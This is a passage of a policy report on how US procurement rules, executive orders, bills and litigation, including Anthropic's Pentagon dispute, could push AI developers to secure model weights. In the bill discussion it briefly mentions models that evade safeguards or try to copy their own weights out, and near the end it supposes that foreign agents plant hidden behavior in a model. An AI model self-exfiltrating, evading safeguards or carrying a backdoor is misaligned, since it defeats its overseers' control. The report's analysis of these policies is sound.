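Where the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted inconsistently with the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. One of the policies calls for rigorous measures to protect the confidentiality of AI systems "across the national security enterprise". The memorandum defines that enterprise as a set of government agencies, so weak security on Tamarack's training cluster would be a doubtful reason for termination, though an agency might argue that a developer that kept resisting such measures had violated the policy.

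The Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the NSA must write a joint strategy and guidance setting baseline AI security practices. The practices are for the same government agencies, although the stated aim is to protect "America's most critical AI systems". The memorandum's definition of AI security runs "from design through deployment" and covers models, data and computing infrastructure, so officials could include the systems on which developers train models. They would still need a contract term to bind a developer, which the Pentagon could add when it implements section 1513.

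The part of the memorandum on partnerships with willing companies would help a developer most. It directs agencies to help companies secure their most advanced AI, and suggests that agencies share threat intelligence, run joint attack exercises, help vet staff and improve data center security. Agencies may also support security research that companies can't undertake alone. RAND and the SL5 Task Force consider much the same kinds of help necessary against the strongest states. Help with vetting could be especially useful to Tamarack, since most of its researchers can't get clearances.

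The memorandum doesn't make contracts depend on joining a partnership. An agency could still start giving partners a better rating in its evaluations, as Tillipman expects agencies to do with the model review. Joining would show that Tamarack was cooperating, but not that its weights were safe. To find out whether they were safe, an agency would need to see the results of the exercises and check whether Tamarack had fixed the weaknesses they exposed.

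| | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Requires of agencies | A classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary review | Protection against vendor shut-off, baseline security practices, and termination of some contracts |
| Asks of companies | Early access to covered models and help in choosing trusted partners | Security partnerships, if they are willing |
| Says about weights | Nothing specific, but sets a general policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft | Nothing specific, but offers help in securing advanced AI, including against distillation |

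Crowell & Moring, a law firm that represents contractors, predicts in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that agencies will turn the memorandum's main policies into contract requirements. Ward & Berry, another such firm, describes the memorandum in *Harden It or Ship It?* as an implementation document for using AI at scale, which suggests that many of those requirements will be about reliable supply.

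### Deadlines and secrecy

All the deadlines in the two documents had passed by early October 2026. The table lists the products most relevant to developers' security.

| Due | Product | Provision for publication |
|---|---|---|
| August 1 | Benchmark for covered frontier models | Classified, with results shared with developers as appropriate |
| August 1 | Voluntary framework for reviewing models | None stated |
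| September 3 | Classified annex to the memorandum | Classified |
| September 3 | Policy on AI in national security systems | None stated |
| September 3 | Plan for computing resources, including high-security facilities | None stated |
| October 3 | Updated procurement processes | None stated |
| October 3 | Security partnerships with companies | None stated |
| October 3 | Joint strategy with baseline security practices | Publication after White House review |
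| October 3 | Methods for testing high-security AI systems | Publication where appropriate |

As of early December it was unclear which of these the agencies had finished. They could have completed the benchmark and the annex without any public sign, and companies may prefer not to announce a security partnership. The baseline practices would be the most informative for a developer, because they could show whether officials regard training systems as part of the AI they need to protect.

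On October 14, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Cantwell and Rounds had urged the administration to mandate federal AI safety standards and independent testing. Their request suggests that they were not satisfied with voluntary measures and saw no adequate mandate in place by then.

### The civilian AI clause

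GSA's clause for civilian purchases shows how quickly an agency can create binding terms without Congress. GSA released the first draft on March 6, 2026, and planned to add the clause to its schedule of pre-negotiated contracts. Later that month it postponed the addition and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA released a revised draft in June, and the clause took effect in October, about seven months after the first draft.

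Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) shows that by June the clause's title referred to data within AI systems instead of the systems themselves. The June draft also gave contractors more protection, including a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties and a chance to correct problems before termination for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections in August, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

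The final clause gives the government considerable control over the model it uses. Will reports that agencies may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses. They may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers worse.

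These rights would reveal little about Tamarack's defenses. Automated tests can show how a model answers, and perhaps whether it is easy to imitate through distillation, but not who can copy its weights. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The theft of weights from a training cluster that held no government data would probably not be a violation. The clause's requirements on foreign ownership and control concern where a model comes from, not whether a foreign state could steal an American one.

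If GSA learned from another source that a theft had occurred, it could still suspend Tamarack's model, since it doesn't need to give a reason. That would put some pressure on Tamarack to prevent thefts, but it would also give the company a reason not to disclose them.

The clause is not yet a permanent regulation. GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts on November 6. It has also promised formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but has set no dates for that process. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier commenters were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

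### Eligibility for contracts

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed tying eligibility for federal contracts to federal review. The review would immediately become a pass/fail condition, without the gradual pressure that Tillipman describes. This condition would also be easier for outsiders to see than preferences spread across many solicitations.

An eligibility rule could apply to the whole company, including its parent and affiliates, instead of the system it sells. A reviewer could then look beyond the government enclave.

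Whether such a condition protected weights would depend on what the reviewers examined. If eligibility depended only on a test of the model's cyber capabilities, Tamarack could qualify without changing its training cluster. If reviewers also had to confirm that Tamarack met a security standard for every copy of the weights, the rule would be much closer to the contract clause that SL4 requires. If none of the leading developers met the standard, agencies could set a later deadline or grant temporary exceptions, but exceptions for the most capable models would excuse the developers whose weights are most worth stealing.

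### The Senate's reporting bills

The October 2026 bill by Banks and Gillibrand would use a procurement statute to get information about developers' security. Vincent reports that the Pentagon would have 180 days to issue the reporting rules. The reports would cover access to weights, as well as cases where a model had evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. Banks said the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats".

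Gillibrand had introduced a related bill on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would put the reporting duty directly into contracts.

| | June bill | October bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that develop or provide a frontier model, as designated by the Secretary, under a Pentagon agreement | Mainly those with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more |
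| Legal form | A clause in new agreements, added to existing ones within 90 days of enactment | Regulations within 180 days of enactment |
| Theft of weights | Report within 72 hours of discovery | Report within 72 hours of discovery |
| Who can reach the weights | No regular disclosure in the reporting section | Disclosure, certified as accurate at least every 90 days |
| Security measures | None required in the reporting section | Voluntary guidance |

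The June bill's clause would apply to any AI model that the contractor "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided". If Tamarack signed the agreement itself, it would have to report the theft of any model from its training cluster, including one it had never sold to the Pentagon. It would also have to report credible evidence of an attempted theft, and any attempt by a model to copy its own weights out. The Pentagon would pass the reports to the NSA's AI Security Center and Cyber Command, among others, which might help Tamarack respond.

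A rule for reporting thefts is useful only if someone notices the thefts. The October bill's regular disclosures would give the Pentagon information before an attack. If the Pentagon learned that 400 people at Tamarack could copy the weights and only 30 at a rival could, it could favor the rival in the next competition. The required reports would then give the rival the kind of evaluation advantage that Tillipman describes, even though the accompanying security guidance was voluntary.

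Neither bill was law by early December 2026. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks linked the insider-threat reporting measure to work on the annual defense act, which Congress had not finished. According to Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an early House draft of that act instead defined an AI incident mainly as a system causing unintended harm, exceeding its approved limits or performing much worse than it should. The theft of a model's weights would not fit that definition well, because the original would keep working normally.

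### Access and control before security

Tillipman was writing before the voluntary framework was due, so the mandate was a forecast. GSA has since created binding terms for AI without Congress, which partly supports that forecast. But GSA did much of this in public, with two rounds of comments, and companies obtained substantial changes. The process was more open than Tillipman feared, although negotiated defense agreements remain largely secret.

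The content of the terms is less encouraging for security. Under the executive order, the government seeks early access to models. NSPM-11 requires protection against shut-off but leaves help with companies' security to voluntary partnerships. GSA's clause protects government data and lets agencies test and suspend models. Among the measures already in force, only section 1513 clearly directs an agency to write binding requirements against model theft, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published them.

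Buyers' incentives probably explain much of this. If Tamarack's service stops during a military operation, the officials who bought it have an immediate problem. The theft of its weights would harm the whole country but wouldn't interrupt those officials' work. A program office will therefore ask for reliable access before it puts its budget and bargaining power toward securing a training cluster it doesn't use.

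The president could change those priorities by directing agencies to favor developers that protect every copy of their weights, or the Pentagon could do so by putting the NSPM-11 baseline practices into the contract terms required by section 1513. Either step would use procedures agencies already have, and Tamarack would probably respond more readily if several large buyers applied the same standard.

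## What limits the government's power to impose security terms?

A presidential order telling agencies to favor developers that protect every copy of their weights would need a legal basis, and it would work only if developers wanted federal business enough to comply. Courts disagree about how much a president can demand of contractors. The best evidence on bargaining power comes from Anthropic, which refused a Pentagon contract term in February 2026 and lost its defense business.

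The legal limits depend on how much of a company's operations a term covers. Suppose the government is considering two clauses for Tamarack. The enclave clause would cover only the systems that serve agencies. The weights clause would cover every copy of the model's weights, including those on the training cluster and the commercial service.

### Economy and efficiency

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set policies for federal purchasing. Its stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying and supplying goods and services. Presidents have used it to issue orders on matters as varied as job discrimination and workplace notices about union dues.

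The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, decided in 1979 by the full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. To slow inflation, President Carter had set voluntary limits on wages and prices, and he ordered agencies to deny contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that did not observe them. Labor unions sued, but the court upheld the order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus", or connection, between the limits and economical purchasing. The court reasoned that holding down prices would save the government money over time, even if agencies sometimes had to reject the lowest bid. Because the limits applied to a company's whole business, the case is a useful precedent for the weights clause. But the judges added that their decision did not give the president unlimited authority.

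An order also cannot conflict with another statute. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's ban on contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labor law let employers do so.

The 1949 act was tested again in September 2021, when President Biden required contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, including some who did no federal work but shared a workplace with people who did. The government argued that vaccinated employees would miss less work. Appeals courts for the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, which cover parts of the South and Midwest, left injunctions against the order at least partly in place. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the act is about making the government's purchasing efficient, not contractors' workforces. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, upheld the order in 2023 but vacated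 its decision after Biden revoked the mandate.

Courts split differently over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. The Tenth Circuit accepted in 2024 that better pay could improve contractors' work. The Fifth Circuit had rejected the vaccine order but upheld the wage order in 2025, reasoning that the wage order governed employers' conduct rather than employees' medical decisions. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the wage order in November 2024, holding that the act's statement of purpose does not by itself empower the president to act. The Supreme Court declined to consider the question in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order two months later.

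The enclave clause would probably satisfy all these courts. An agency that buys a service has an obvious interest in keeping intruders from reading its documents, and other statutes already require the agency to protect them.

The weights clause is harder to justify on grounds of economy, because a theft from the training cluster would not interrupt the agency's service or raise its price. The government could argue that a thief can search a stolen copy for weaknesses and exploit them against the original, and that a military model is worth less once an adversary has it too. Both arguments are good ones for the Pentagon, but they are weak for an agency that uses the model to summarize letters.

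Under *Kahn*, a weights clause for defense contracts would have a fair chance of being upheld, since the savings in that case were also indirect. The Fifth Circuit's distinction would also help, because the clause regulates how a company runs its own systems. The reasoning of the Sixth and Ninth Circuits weighs against the clause, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit and where they might be able to sue. Some of the judges who blocked the vaccine order also wanted clear authority from Congress for a measure of such economic and political importance. A weights clause would affect far fewer people, but it could slow research across a very large industry.

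Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act removes much of this doubt for the Pentagon. Congress has told the Pentagon to require protection against the theft of AI systems, so a clause based on that section would not have to rest on economy and efficiency. An agency can also negotiate a clause protecting model weights under its ordinary power to make contracts. The 1949 act matters most if a president wants every civilian agency to use such a clause.

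### Conditions beyond the funded program

The First Amendment sets a separate limit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (AOSI) (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may decide which activities it pays for but may not use the money to control speech outside the funded program. The requirement did control such speech, because a group could not profess a belief during its funded work and disown it the rest of the time.

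The enclave clause raises no such problem because it applies only to the service the government is buying. The weights clause extends beyond that service, but the AOSI rule would probably not invalidate it, because encrypting a file and restricting who can copy it are conduct rather than speech. In 2006 the Court upheld a law withholding federal funds from universities that excluded military recruiters. It reasoned that the law regulated the universities' conduct, not their speech.

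A badly drafted weights clause could still restrict speech. If it banned publishing weights, developers that release their models openly might object, and some courts have treated computer code as expression. If it stopped a developer's staff from criticizing the government's security standard, AOSI would be directly relevant. Officials could avoid most of these disputes by limiting the clause to storage, access and copying.

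### The contract's share of revenue

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount, its payments would have been about 0.15 percent of that revenue. A year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the same $25 million would have been about 1.8 percent, so revenue growth alone reduced the agreement's share by more than nine-tenths.

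A contract like Anthropic's is a poor incentive to rebuild a training cluster. In the earlier invented example, strict access rules cost Tamarack $150 million a year by delaying its research. The contract would bring in at most $100 million a year, and Tamarack would have to cover the cost of providing the service from that.

But the comparison leaves out most of what a developer could gain or lose. As The Intercept reported, the 2025 prototypes became the basis for AI tools that the Pentagon now uses across its classified networks, so a company that turned down the first agreement might have missed much larger ones. The $200 million also excludes sales through resellers and integrators such as Palantir. Federal approval may reassure banks and hospitals that have no good way to judge a developer's security themselves.

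Exclusion could cost Anthropic far more than the agreement was worth. The company estimated that a complete ban on business with federal agencies and defense contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's ceiling. Anthropic had an interest in making the harm look large, but the government did not rebut the estimate. More than a hundred business customers had told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

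### The "any lawful use" memo

Anthropic did not get into this position through weak security. The California court's order records that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its models were also authorized for sensitive unclassified work. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

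In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

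Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy on January 9, 2026. In his AI strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, with a deadline of 180 days, according to Tillipman. He also told the Pentagon to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this instruction as covering technical safeguards, such as a model's trained refusals, as well as contract terms.

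Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to meet defense needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

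Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to transition. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

### Two statutes and two courts

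Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive review of actions under one of the statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defense law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
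| Effect on a supplier | Exclusion from work on national security systems | Exclusion from an agency's contracts and related subcontracts |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

In March, the California court suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's directive and Hegseth's wider ban. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that all three were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. Lin also found that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid defense contractors from all business with Anthropic.

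The Pentagon's security argument changed during the case. Emil Michael, its technology chief, had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to the copies on Pentagon systems and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned to do so, or that the existing tests would miss such tampering.

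The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In April the court had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the definition of supply-chain risk does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and some government users had already run into those refusals. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The majority considered these facts enough to leave the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

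Anthropic lost its D.C. Circuit case even though it had no remote access. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the statute to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on dictionary definitions even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

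The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the statutes define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers, and neither ruling would stop it from declining to buy a model because the developer rejects a contract term. The courts did disagree about motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that it was responding to the refusal of an essential term.

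On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The petition was still pending in late November, and the section 4713 exclusion remained in force.

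### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude in strikes on Iran after Hegseth's ban. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

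Other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) called the government's position "an awkward needle to thread".

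The Pentagon did find other suppliers, beginning with OpenAI on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. By then, the Pentagon's own 180-day limit for removing Claude had just passed. Michael also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong reason to present the change as a success.

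Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on one model a mistake, because any developer could fall behind. Having several suppliers also strengthens the Pentagon in negotiations. If Tamarack refuses a security clause and three other models already run on the same networks, officials can threaten to replace Tamarack without putting operations at risk. But each supplier also gets a smaller share of the work, so it has less reason to accept an expensive clause.

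Anthropic's revenue growth is also evidence that the company could withstand losing the Pentagon's business. The section 4713 exclusion stayed in force after March, yet revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, though it might have grown faster with the Pentagon as a customer. The figures do not show whether Anthropic could have withstood the wider measures, which might have led other companies to drop it too, because the California court had blocked them. A president who threatened a developer with a similar boycott over a security clause would face the same legal obstacles.

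### Permitted uses and security

The dispute was over what the Pentagon could do with Claude, not how Anthropic protected it. Anthropic said that dropping its restrictions would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. A clause on securing model weights would not require Anthropic to compromise its principles in the same way, and the company already favors stronger security across the industry. It would probably object to the cost, the delay and competitors escaping the same rules. The parties could settle those objections with money, deadlines and a common standard more easily than they could settle a disagreement about autonomous weapons.

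The dispute does show that the Pentagon will give up an important supplier over a term it considers essential, even though Claude was deeply embedded in military systems. The Pentagon was concerned about tampering with future versions of Claude, and it could have asked for security terms to address this, such as an inspection of Anthropic's training systems or a record of every change to the weights. Lin found no discussion of less intrusive measures in the government's record, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a detailed inquiry.

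Section 4713 might also give the Pentagon a way to press a developer about security. Suppose foreign agents could enter Tamarack's training cluster and plant hidden behavior in its next model. This is a risk of sabotage in the ordinary sense, and it would probably meet even Henderson's narrower definition, because the agents would act secretly and with hostile intent. An exclusion on this ground might therefore survive even if the full court sided with Anthropic.

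Theft alone fits section 4713 less well. The statute covers extracting data only if the purpose or result is to spy on, disrupt or manipulate the product or the information on it. A thief who copies the weights to run them elsewhere does not interfere with the Pentagon's service. The Pentagon would have to argue that the thief would use the stolen copy to plan attacks on the original. It would also have to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. A weights clause would be one such measure, so the Pentagon's case would be stronger if it had first offered Tamarack the clause and Tamarack had refused.

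Using the statute this way could discourage developers from selling to the military at all. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive purchasing tool and creates uncertainty for commercial technology firms. CCIA, a trade association, supported Anthropic in court, so its objection is unsurprising, but the risk to suppliers is real. A developer that never sells to the Pentagon can't lose defense contracts for refusing a term. If strict security terms came with the threat of being publicly designated a national security risk, some developers might turn down a contract worth 0.15 percent of revenue.

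The Pentagon's desire for speed may be a greater obstacle to security terms than the law or the developers. Hegseth's January memo stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 later directed agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly. If officials had to reject a new model until its developer had separated its servers and limited outbound data, they could wait two years for it.

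Military users are impatient as well. One US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox. The time comparison is one person's estimate, and the restrictions apply to government users, not to a developer's researchers. But officials who already find the government's AI tools too limited are unlikely to ask for security terms that would delay the next model.

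## How is compliance checked, and what happens when it fails?

If the Pentagon accepted some delay and Tamarack signed a clause requiring it to protect every copy of its weights, officials would then have to check whether Tamarack was complying and decide what to do if it wasn't. The Pentagon has faced both problems with its ordinary contractors since 2016, when it began putting NIST SP 800-171 into all its contracts.

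### Who does the checking

An agency can accept a company's own assessment of its security, require an assessment by an accredited outside firm, or send government assessors. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites Pentagon cost estimates for the first two. A self-assessment costs a contractor about $14,300 a year, and an outside assessment with certification about $37,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures themselves.

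| | Self-assessment | Accredited outside firm | Government assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The company | The government, apart from the company's preparation |
| What they examine | The company's own plans and systems | Documents, staff and systems within the scope of the rules | The security plan and an interview, or the systems themselves on site |
| What the government learns | A score | The firm's findings | What its own staff observed |
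| How often | Every one to three years | Every year for FedRAMP, every three years under the original CMMC plan | Typically every three years |

The interval between government assessments comes from ITG, a consultancy, which says assessors may return sooner if a particular risk appears. The Pentagon assigns "low" confidence to a company's self-assessment, "medium" if officials have reviewed the company's plan and interviewed its staff, and "high" only if they have confirmed the safeguards on site.

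Outside firms get their fees from the companies they assess, so someone has to check the firms too. For CMMC, an assessment center at the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) does this and also carries out all Level 3 assessments. The outside assessments do not seem to be a formality, since only 63 percent of the contractors that had been through one said they passed on the first attempt, according to a 2026 survey covered by the trade publication MeriTalk.

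These assessors examine only the systems the rules cover, so Tamarack's clause would have to give the assessor the right to enter the training cluster, read its access logs and try to copy the weights. The clause would also have to protect the assessor's report, since a list of the cluster's weaknesses would be very useful to a spy.

### Self-attestation among defense contractors

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits, conducted between 2018 and 2023, of 29 contractors that had promised to meet NIST SP 800-171. Four of the audits found contractors that did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and four found contractors that were slow to find or fix weaknesses in their networks. These failures involve some of the most basic defenses in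 the standard. One of the five, a 2020 audit concerning the Pentagon's AI data and technology, covered only two contractors but produced 14 cybersecurity recommendations.

The auditors also faulted contracting officials, consistently finding that they had no process for verifying compliance. Of the 116 recommendations in the five audits, 24 were still open in October 2023, some after four years. A September 2020 rule required contracting officers to verify compliance, but the DoD Office of Inspector General noted that it applied only to contracts the Pentagon awarded or extended after November 30 of that year.

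Schoemaker cites a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers in which 70 percent claimed compliance based on self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. Scores have risen since, but Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that contractors doubt them. The audits covered a tiny share of the Pentagon's suppliers, and the inspector general may have chosen companies that looked risky. Still, both the audits and the surveys suggest that suppliers tend to rate themselves too highly.

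Tamarack has far more security staff than a typical supplier and would probably do better on passwords. But it would be just as free to assess itself leniently on matters of judgment, such as whether 300 researchers need to be able to copy the weights.

### CSET's lessons

Schoemaker draws five lessons from this history. Agencies should match safeguards to risk, audit only where the risk justifies the expense, and train their own staff before the rules take effect. They should use outside auditors but keep the final decision for the government, and they should write incident reporting into contracts.

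After a 2019 audit found deficiencies at nine contractors, the Pentagon planned to make most suppliers pass an outside assessment before they could win a contract. Industry objected to the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private firms would in effect be doing the government's job of deciding who could bid. After 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of companies needing an outside assessment from 221,286 to 78,085. A shortage of assessors contributed to the July 2026 pause in the requirement, according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will use government-led evaluations and self-assessments during the pause.

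Auditing the security of model weights means examining a company's practices, because whether a spy can copy Tamarack's weights depends on who can log in to the cluster, how Tamarack hires and what its staff may take home. Schoemaker thought outside audits would suit AI because an auditor would examine a single product instead of a company's practices as a whole. That is true of the service an agency buys, but not of the security of the weights.

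### The MORSECORP case

A false self-assessment can be expensive, as the aerospace engineering company MORSECORP found in 2025. Its Army and Air Force contracts required all 110 safeguards in NIST SP 800-171. Contractors report their compliance to the Pentagon as a score, which starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each safeguard they have not implemented, depending on how much harm the gap could do. The lowest possible score is −203.

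In January 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104, which would mean it had missed at most six of the 110 requirements. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. A company must miss at least 51 requirements to score that low. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

The company admitted these facts in a settlement described in the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It also admitted that it had used an outside email host for more than four years without making sure the host met the required standard. For three years it had no consolidated security plan for its systems.

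The government's case rested on the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim of up to $27,018 in 2023. The government alleged that MORSECORP's requests for payment were false because the company knew it had not met the contracts' security terms. The law firm Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to correct its score after an outside assessment. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention any theft of data, and the government did not need to prove one.

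The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. Kevin Berich, who brought this suit, was MORSECORP's head of security, according to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. His lawyers told SecurityWeek that he had raised his concerns in January 2023, about two months before the subpoena. He received $851,000, or 18.5 percent of the settlement. The company had left the consultant's finding uncorrected for months and changed its score only after investigators were involved.

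Such cases are uncommon. MORSECORP's was the ninth cybersecurity settlement since the Justice Department began a cyber-fraud initiative in 2021, and the two largest were $11 million each, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025).

The act could help enforce a clause on model weights. If Tamarack certified that only 20 people could copy its weights, an engineer who knew the true number was 300 would have a reason to report the false certification. Without such a clause, Tamarack would have made no promise about the training cluster, so it could not have lied about keeping one.

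The amounts are also small for a frontier developer. If the Pentagon had paid Tamarack $2 million and a court treated the whole payment as lost, Tamarack would owe $6 million plus penalties. An agency that paid $1 for the service would have lost at most $1, so Tamarack would owe at most $3 plus penalties. A court might well find a smaller loss, because the service worked. Tamarack would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the money it owed.

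### Remedies short of a fraud case

An agency can act against a supplier without proving fraud. It can withhold payment, terminate the agreement or withdraw an authorization the supplier needs. It can also suspend the company from new federal work during an investigation or debar it, usually for up to three years. In an other transaction (OT) agreement, some of these remedies exist only if the parties wrote them in.

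| Remedy | Ordinary FAR contract | OT |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding payment | Under standard clauses | As the parties agreed |
| Termination | Under standard clauses | As the parties agreed |
| Suspension or debarment | Available | Available, under parallel rules for other kinds of agreement |
| Loss of an ATO, FedRAMP certification or facility clearance | Available | Available |
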